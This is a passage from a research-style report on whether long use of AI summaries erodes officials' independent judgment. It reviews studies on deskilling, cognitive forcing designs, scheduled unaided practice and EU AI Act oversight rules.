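The ministry should also publish its main question and method of analysis in advance, because comparing five measurements across several kinds of official would probably turn up at least one alarming difference by chance.

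### Rusty, unmotivated or unable

Officials who score low on the day the ministry removes the AI may have lost some of their judgment, but they may also resent doing by hand what a machine normally does, or need a few files to get back into the habit. The experiments by Liu and colleagues left a similar question open.

The ministry could offer a random half of the officials a reward for correct answers, which would show how much of the loss comes from low effort. It could then have some teams work without AI for a month and take a delayed test. Some of the others could take a relearning test, practising on new files with feedback after each one until they score 75% again. Officials from the waiting teams would need to take the same tests, since practice and repeated testing improve almost everyone's score.

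| Result among former AI users | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Low score, but normal with a reward | Low motivation |
| Low score even with a reward, but normal after a few files | Rustiness |
| Slow recovery, but faster than newcomers learn | Partial loss of skill |
| Recovery no faster than newcomers learn | Skill lost, or never acquired |

Psychologists have measured relearning this way since Hermann Ebbinghaus's experiments on memory in the 1880s. The share of the original learning that someone has kept is:

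savings = 1 − (practice needed to relearn ÷ practice needed to learn from scratch)

If newcomers need 40 files to reach 75% and an official who formerly used AI needs 10, the official needs 75% fewer files than they do. This is rustiness rather than capture, and the department can fix it in a week or two. It can still be serious if people have to take over without warning.

To distinguish lost skill from skill never acquired, the ministry can check whether the official scored well before the AI arrived.

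### Surveys and brain recordings

Much of the best-known evidence on AI and thinking comes from studies that did not test for a loss of independent judgment. A 2025 survey of 666 people by Michael Gerlich, as summarised by Riva and colleagues, found that frequent AI users had lower critical-thinking scores, and a statistical analysis linked this to cognitive offloading. But Gerlich surveyed everyone at one point in time, and the data would look much the same whether AI had weakened people's thinking or people who dislike effortful thinking used AI more. Gerlich later published a correction to the article.

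Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues surveyed 319 knowledge workers, also in 2025. Those more confident in AI reported thinking less critically when they used it, while those more confident in themselves reported thinking more critically. This fits the experiments on trust and checking. However, the workers were reporting their own effort, and less effort is reasonable on an easy task that the AI does well. The survey can't show whether they would still think critically if they had to.

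For *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues recorded electrical activity in the brains of 54 people who wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with neither. Activity in different parts of the brain was least connected in the ChatGPT group. This suggests that people in that group were doing less of the work, as we would expect when a machine is writing the essay. But a recording made while people are using ChatGPT doesn't show that they have become less able to think without it.

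In the experiment's most relevant session, the fourth, former ChatGPT users wrote without it and showed weaker brain connectivity than people who had previously written unaided. But only 18 people took part in that session, nine of whom had previously used ChatGPT, and the other group had already practised this task for three sessions. Even a reliable difference in brain activity would not show a loss of judgment unless there was a matching difference in the essays.

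*AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (Hümmer, Durner and colleagues, 2026) reports three surveys of people at a German university campus over six months. Daily AI use rose from 52% to 96%, while the share who felt able to solve difficult problems on their own fell from 90.0% to 85.7% and then 72.7%. The surveys are too small to confirm the gradual loss that worries people about AI. The 90.0% represents 18 of 20 people and the 72.7% represents 16 of 22, and the 95% interval for the change runs from a fall of about 40 points to a rise of about 5.

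The share of students also rose from 43% to 61% over the three surveys, and students may be less confident than staff. The study had no comparison group without AI, and lower confidence isn't the same as lower ability. On the hardest problem in the last survey, 93.8% of those who had used ChatGPT and rated its answer thought it was right, while only 47.8% of participants' answers were correct. People who misjudge an answer that badly are unlikely to be good judges of whether they've lost a skill. The reported fall in accuracy from 95.2% to 47.8% is between the easiest and hardest problems, not between the first and last surveys.

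These studies are useful for deciding what to test. Even if four of them agree, they can't replace a withdrawal test, because none compares the unaided judgment of people who have used AI for a long time with that of similar people who haven't.

### Results that would count against capture

A claim of capture by AI should be falsifiable, as Carpenter and Moss required of claims of regulatory capture. The ministry should therefore decide in advance which results would show that its officials had not been captured.

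The clearest evidence against a loss would be that officials with a year of AI use judge unaided as well as those without it. Finding no statistically significant difference would not be enough, because a small study can easily miss a large loss. The ministry should choose the largest loss it could tolerate, say 5 points, and check whether the results rule it out. With the sample above, the margin of error is about 3.5 points. A measured difference of zero would rule out a 5-point loss, but a measured fall of 2 points would not, because the true fall could be as large as about 5.5 points.

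The case for capture would also be weaker if officials reached similar decisions whichever fair summary they read, or if they noticed what was missing and opened the file. The same is true if they could write a sound case, without help, for the side they had rejected. If their unaided scores fell but they could still do these things, the ministry would have found deskilling rather than capture and should treat it as a training problem.

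Some results count against the general claim that AI use destroys independent ability. The senior patent lawyers reviewed drafts better after three months with AI, and the support agents worked faster during outages. Riva and colleagues describe an experiment by Contractor and Reyes in which using ordinary AI tools raised undergraduates' unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, with gains still present a week later. None of these studies measured whether people could resist a misleading frame or argue against the AI's conclusion, so someone could become more skilled and more captured at the same time. For example, a lawyer might get better at spotting the faults they learned to look for from the tool while becoming less able to imagine others.

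## Which safeguards preserve independent judgment

Warning people that a writing assistant was biased did not protect their opinions from its influence. Useful safeguards probably have to change what people do, such as what they read first or which cases they decide without the system. Most tests of such procedures measure whether people accept fewer wrong answers in a single session, and very few measure whether people can still do the work alone months later.

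### Deciding before seeing the answer

In a judgment-first procedure, the housing official reads the file, records a decision with reasons, and only then opens the AI summary. The official can still change the decision. Similarly, examiners in some forensic laboratories analyse the evidence before they learn about the suspect.

Judgment-first procedures are one kind of cognitive forcing function, a design that makes people think when they would otherwise accept advice automatically. Zana Buçinca and two co-authors tested three such designs on 199 people in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a substitute with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of meals. Some participants saw its suggestion at once, with an explanation. The others had to answer first, wait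 30 seconds or click a button before seeing it.

| Result | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose the AI's wrong ingredient when the AI was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing people to think made them accept fewer of the AI's errors but did not make them significantly more accurate overall. When the AI was wrong, they still did much worse than people who had no AI. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, so answering first was not clearly better than waiting half a minute.

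The averages imply that forcing gained about 19 points on the meals the AI got wrong and lost about 5 on the others. If q is the share of meals the AI gets wrong, forcing breaks even when:

19q = 5(1 − q)

This gives q = 0.21, so forcing would reduce accuracy if the AI were wrong less than about a fifth of the time. The 5-point loss is a rough estimate and could be due to chance. Still, a department might do best to use the procedure only for decisions where the system is often wrong or where someone could lose their home because of a mistake.

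Participants also found the forcing designs more complex. When the AI was wrong, the designs helped people identify the right ingredient to replace, whether or not they enjoyed effortful thinking. But only those who enjoyed it also became significantly better at choosing the right substitute.

Other results are less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. *Who Does What?* cites research in which forcing may have worsened automation bias.

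The questions people have to answer may also affect the result. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) gave 214 people AI-written plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained a planted error. People who had to identify an assumption behind the plan accepted fewer faulty drafts than people who had to imagine a key step failing. But neither group differed significantly from people who only clicked "Proceed". Everyone had already seen the draft, so the questions may have come too late to help.

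### Time to work alone

Judgment-first procedures must give people enough time to form a first judgment. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) asked 393 people to write an essay justifying a decision on a civic issue. Participants had either 10 or 30 minutes to work with a set of documents that varied in relevance and reliability. Different groups could use a GPT-4o chatbot, which had access to the documents, at different times. Essays scored higher if they made more valid arguments.

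| Chatbot available | Essay score, 10 minutes | Essay score, 30 minutes | Recall of documents, 30 minutes | One-sidedness, 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First third | 3.80 | 4.51 | 2.23 | 3.79 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 | 2.03 | 3.34 |
| Final third | 1.86 | 5.77 | 2.56 | 3.42 |
| Never | 2.75 | 5.76 | 2.99 | 4.41 |

When people were given 10 minutes, those who had the chatbot at the start wrote significantly better essays than those who got it at the end. When they were given 30 minutes, those who began without it scored higher on average, but the differences between individual groups were not statistically significant. People who had the chatbot throughout remembered significantly less of the documents than people who never had it.

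The most encouraging result came from people who worked alone for 20 minutes before getting the chatbot. They made about as many arguments as people without it, but their essays were significantly less one-sided. An AI system may therefore be more useful for challenging a view than for supplying the first one. A department that asks for a first judgment but allows only ten minutes per file could make worse decisions than it did before asking for one.

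### Partial answers and feedback

Withholding part of an answer has had limited success. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, people looked for the shortest path through a network or corrected short texts. They were given a suggested solution with a full explanation, a partial explanation or none. People accepted fewer wrong suggestions with a partial explanation than with none, but full explanations worked better. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports a test in which people saw a model's top two answers. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points on questions the model got right. On questions it got wrong, the gain was 5.3 points and not statistically significant.

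The results may be uneven because explanations help only when they make answers easier to check. According to *AI Watchdog*, five studies with 731 people found that explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the task alone.

A department could also give each official a monthly record of the faulty summaries they accepted and the sound ones they rejected. Puzzle-solvers who got rewards and immediate feedback rejected more of a chatbot's wrong answers, though that experiment did not test feedback alone. Feedback also requires a known right answer, so it can help officials judge arrears totals but not how far illness should excuse the arrears. Asking people to reflect on their own confidence takes less work but seems less promising. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), it did not substantially improve people's ability to tell when to follow the system.

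### Showing officials another frame

A supplier can make a summary's frame easier to question by linking each statement to the page it came from. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes research in which explanations increased people's trust in both right and wrong answers, while sources made them less likely to accept wrong ones. But readers can't use these links to find a letter that the summary omits.

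Changing the reading order might do more. *First Impressions* (2026), a study of AI summaries of user reviews, found that the summaries influenced people most when read first and much less when read after the original reviews. People were also more sceptical when they saw both together. The housing department could show officials the latest letters from the tenant and the landlord before the summary. Reading them would take a few minutes instead of the hour needed for the whole file, but someone would have to decide which documents come first.

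A second, independently produced summary could catch some omissions. Suppose each summary has a 20% chance of leaving out an important letter. If the two systems make mistakes independently, both will omit it only 4% of the time. With a correlation of ρ between their omissions, the chance becomes:

0.04 + 0.16ρ

At ρ = 0.5 it is 12%, so a second summary from the same model might add little. The department could use a different supplier, or ask one system for the tenant's best case and another for the landlord's. The official then has to read two pages, and may feel too reassured when the summaries agree.

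The department could also ask a colleague to use the file to argue for the decision the official is about to reject. This gives the colleague practice at the ability that capture erodes. However, the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found in 2001 that people who truly disagreed prompted more original thinking in a group than people told to play devil's advocate. Assigned dissent can become a formality, and it takes a second person's time, so it probably suits difficult appeals better than routine ones.

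### Scheduled work without AI

Aviation has the best-known guidance on practising without automation. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to give pilots more opportunities to fly by hand, for instance when workload is low. It warned that continuous use of automation could weaken pilots' ability to recover quickly when an aircraft gets into trouble.

The guidance is sensible, but the evidence for it is weaker than one might expect. In the 747 simulator study by Casner and colleagues, pilots had mostly kept their hand-flying skills with little practice, but they had more trouble keeping track of their position and recognising faulty instruments. A pilot who steers by hand while the computer works out the route may therefore be practising the skill that needs it least. Housing officials would make a similar mistake if they practised weighing illness against arrears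 from a summary but never searched a whole file.

*Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy* (Mori, Kopylov and colleagues, December 2025) sets out the position of the European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy. At least 90% of the experts who voted supported each of its six statements. Under the curriculum, doctors should have basic competence in standard procedures before they use AI, and should learn about automation bias and algorithm aversion. Hospitals should also monitor measures such as the adenoma detection rate before, during and after they introduce a system.

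Mori and colleagues add that hospitals may need a "washout period" without the tool to see how it has affected doctors' own ability, and may consider removing it if it has done harm. They do not recommend a regular amount of work without AI, and they take no position on when trainees should start using it, because there is too little evidence. The statements rest on expert opinion. Of those who voted, 97% agreed that doctors should learn not to rely exclusively on AI, but their agreement is not evidence that such training works.

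Hospitals would also have to combine results from many doctors to reliably detect a fall as large as the one in Poland, which could easily go unnoticed in one doctor's figures. If a doctor finds adenomas in 28% of 100 unaided examinations, that rate has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points either way.

### Better decisions now or skill later

*Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment with 628 people, which found that a safeguard can protect skill without making people any better at rejecting errors. Participants chose the best of seven exercises for fictional characters. They did five cases alone, then 14 with or without a simulated AI, then five more alone. An ordinary explanation gave the reasons for the AI's choice, while a contrastive one compared that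 choice with the answer a person would probably have given.

| Help during the 14 cases | Correct in those cases | Followed the AI when it was wrong | Correct afterwards, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | – | 32% |
| Ordinary explanation | 58% | 58% | 39% |
| Contrastive explanation | 56% | 58% | 47% |
| Own answer first, then contrastive explanation | 57% | 59% | 43% |

People who saw contrastive explanations later did significantly better on their own than people who saw ordinary ones, but they accepted just as many wrong suggestions. Answering first did not reduce those errors either, though *To Trust or to Think* suggests it should, and it made people feel less competent. A department that tested only whether people caught planted errors would have missed the benefit of contrastive explanations.

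A system can also supply information and leave the conclusion to the person. Gajos and Mamykina tested this in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (2022). People learned when they got only an explanation and had to reach their own decision, but not when the explanation came with a recommendation. The guarded tutor in the Turkish school trial worked on a similar principle.

Good results with AI are a poor guide to how well people will do alone. In a course on mathematical proofs described in *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026), students with earlier access to AI got higher homework marks but did not do significantly better on an exam without it. In a board-game experiment, *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) found that people who did better with AI tended to do worse without it (a correlation of −0.31).

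Contrastive explanations improved people's unaided skill within a single session of learning a new task. This is evidence that a design can help beginners learn, but not that it keeps an experienced official's skills intact for years. Scheduled practice is the most plausible way to do that, because people maintain skills by using them, though little evidence supports any particular schedule.

### What practice costs

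If a system is usually better than a person, someone may be worse off when the person works without it. If AI raises adenoma detection by about 8 percentage points, as randomised trials suggest, doctors performing 100 examinations without it would find adenomas in about eight fewer patients. The difference may be smaller in everyday use, since Mori and colleagues cite an analysis of non-randomised studies in which the tools did not improve detection.

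The housing department can estimate the extra errors and hours its safeguards would cause. Suppose officials decide 90% of appeals correctly with AI and 80% without it, and reading a file takes an hour longer than reading a summary. The table combines these figures with the earlier model, in which skill runs from 0 to 1. The figures and the model's rates of skill gain and loss are invented.

| Appeals decided from the file alone | Long-run skill in the model | Extra hours per 1,000 appeals | Extra wrong decisions per 1,000 appeals |
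|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.36 | 100 | 10 |
| 20% | 0.56 | 200 | 20 |
| 50% | 0.83 | 500 | 50 |

The department can avoid many of the extra wrong decisions if officials read the summary after recording their own decision and before making it final. Tenants then keep most of the benefit of the system, and the main drawback is the extra time. Comparing the summary with their own decision also gives officials feedback, which helped people learn in the exercise experiment. However, officials may try less hard if they know help is coming. They could do some of their practice on closed cases, which would pose no risk to tenants.

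Not everyone needs the same amount of practice. The department might have newcomers read most of their files in full for the first year, then reduce the share. It could keep enough experienced staff in practice to check the system and take over if it fails. A dependency index could show whether the schedule was working, as long as it reported unaided scores separately.

Even a little practice may be a waste for skills that no longer matter. Officials have little reason to add up arrears by hand if the ledger can do it reliably. Practice is most justified where the system's errors are hard to see, or where people would have to take over at short notice.

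### The legal duty to oversee AI

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. Developers must also enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system, especially one that provides information or recommendations for human decisions.

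Awareness is a low standard, since warnings did little to help people who used biased writing assistants. Article 14 does not set a minimum rate at which overseers must catch errors, or require tests of their unaided skill. For some systems that identify people from biometric data, such as their faces, two people must separately confirm a match, which is closer to a real second opinion. Some police and border work is exempt. Another article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

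None of these duties applies yet. They were due to apply to many high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, moved that date to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms that the delay covers the part of the Act that contains Article 14. The December 2027 date applies to certain uses in areas such as employment, education and law enforcement. For AI built into products already covered by EU safety rules, the date is 2 August 2028, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

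The Act may not cover every tool that shapes a decision. A system can fall outside the high-risk category if it only does preparatory work for a human assessment, and a supplier could argue that summarizing a case is preparatory. But a summary can influence the decision as much as a recommendation can.

### Whether oversight rules can do harm

Ben Green, who ran the bail and loan experiments with Chen, argues that oversight rules can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he examined 41 such policies and found that people mostly can't do the checking the policies expect. He also found that a government can therefore use the promise of human review to justify adopting a faulty system, then blame the reviewer when something goes wrong.

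An experiment described by Sánchez supports the first point. In it, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When a suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones. Working conditions can make checking even harder. Green says in a newspaper interview, quoted by Hindi (2025) in *Green*, that overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review.

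The Wisconsin case about COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, illustrates the second point. The court let judges consider the scores as long as they did not determine the sentence, and it required written warnings about the tool's limitations. The court thus relied partly on the judge's discretion to justify using a tool whose workings the defendant could not examine.

Green proposes that before an agency adopts an algorithm, it should have to show that using one is appropriate and provide evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then have a chance to review and approve the plan.

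People sometimes oversee algorithms well, as child-welfare staff in Allegheny County did when scores were too low. Their success is a good objection to the view that oversight always fails, but it also supports Green's demand for evidence, since few agencies can assume that their staff have the same access to original records and the same experience from before the tool was introduced.

Another reply is that catching errors is only one reason to involve a person. The legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price argued in 2023 that people in automated systems can have several roles, including protecting the dignity of those affected and taking responsibility for decisions. A tenant may reasonably want a person to hear the appeal even if that person is no more accurate than the machine. But the department should then say that this is the official's role and not count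 the official as a check on the system's mistakes.

Green's proposal also has drawbacks. A long approval process could delay a system that would help tenants, and an agency that has already lost its expertise may be unable to judge the evidence it has to present. Planted-error tests would make the evidence easier to judge, because the public can understand the results without knowing how the system works. If officials catch only 10% of serious errors, for example, the department has no basis for telling tenants that human review will protect them.
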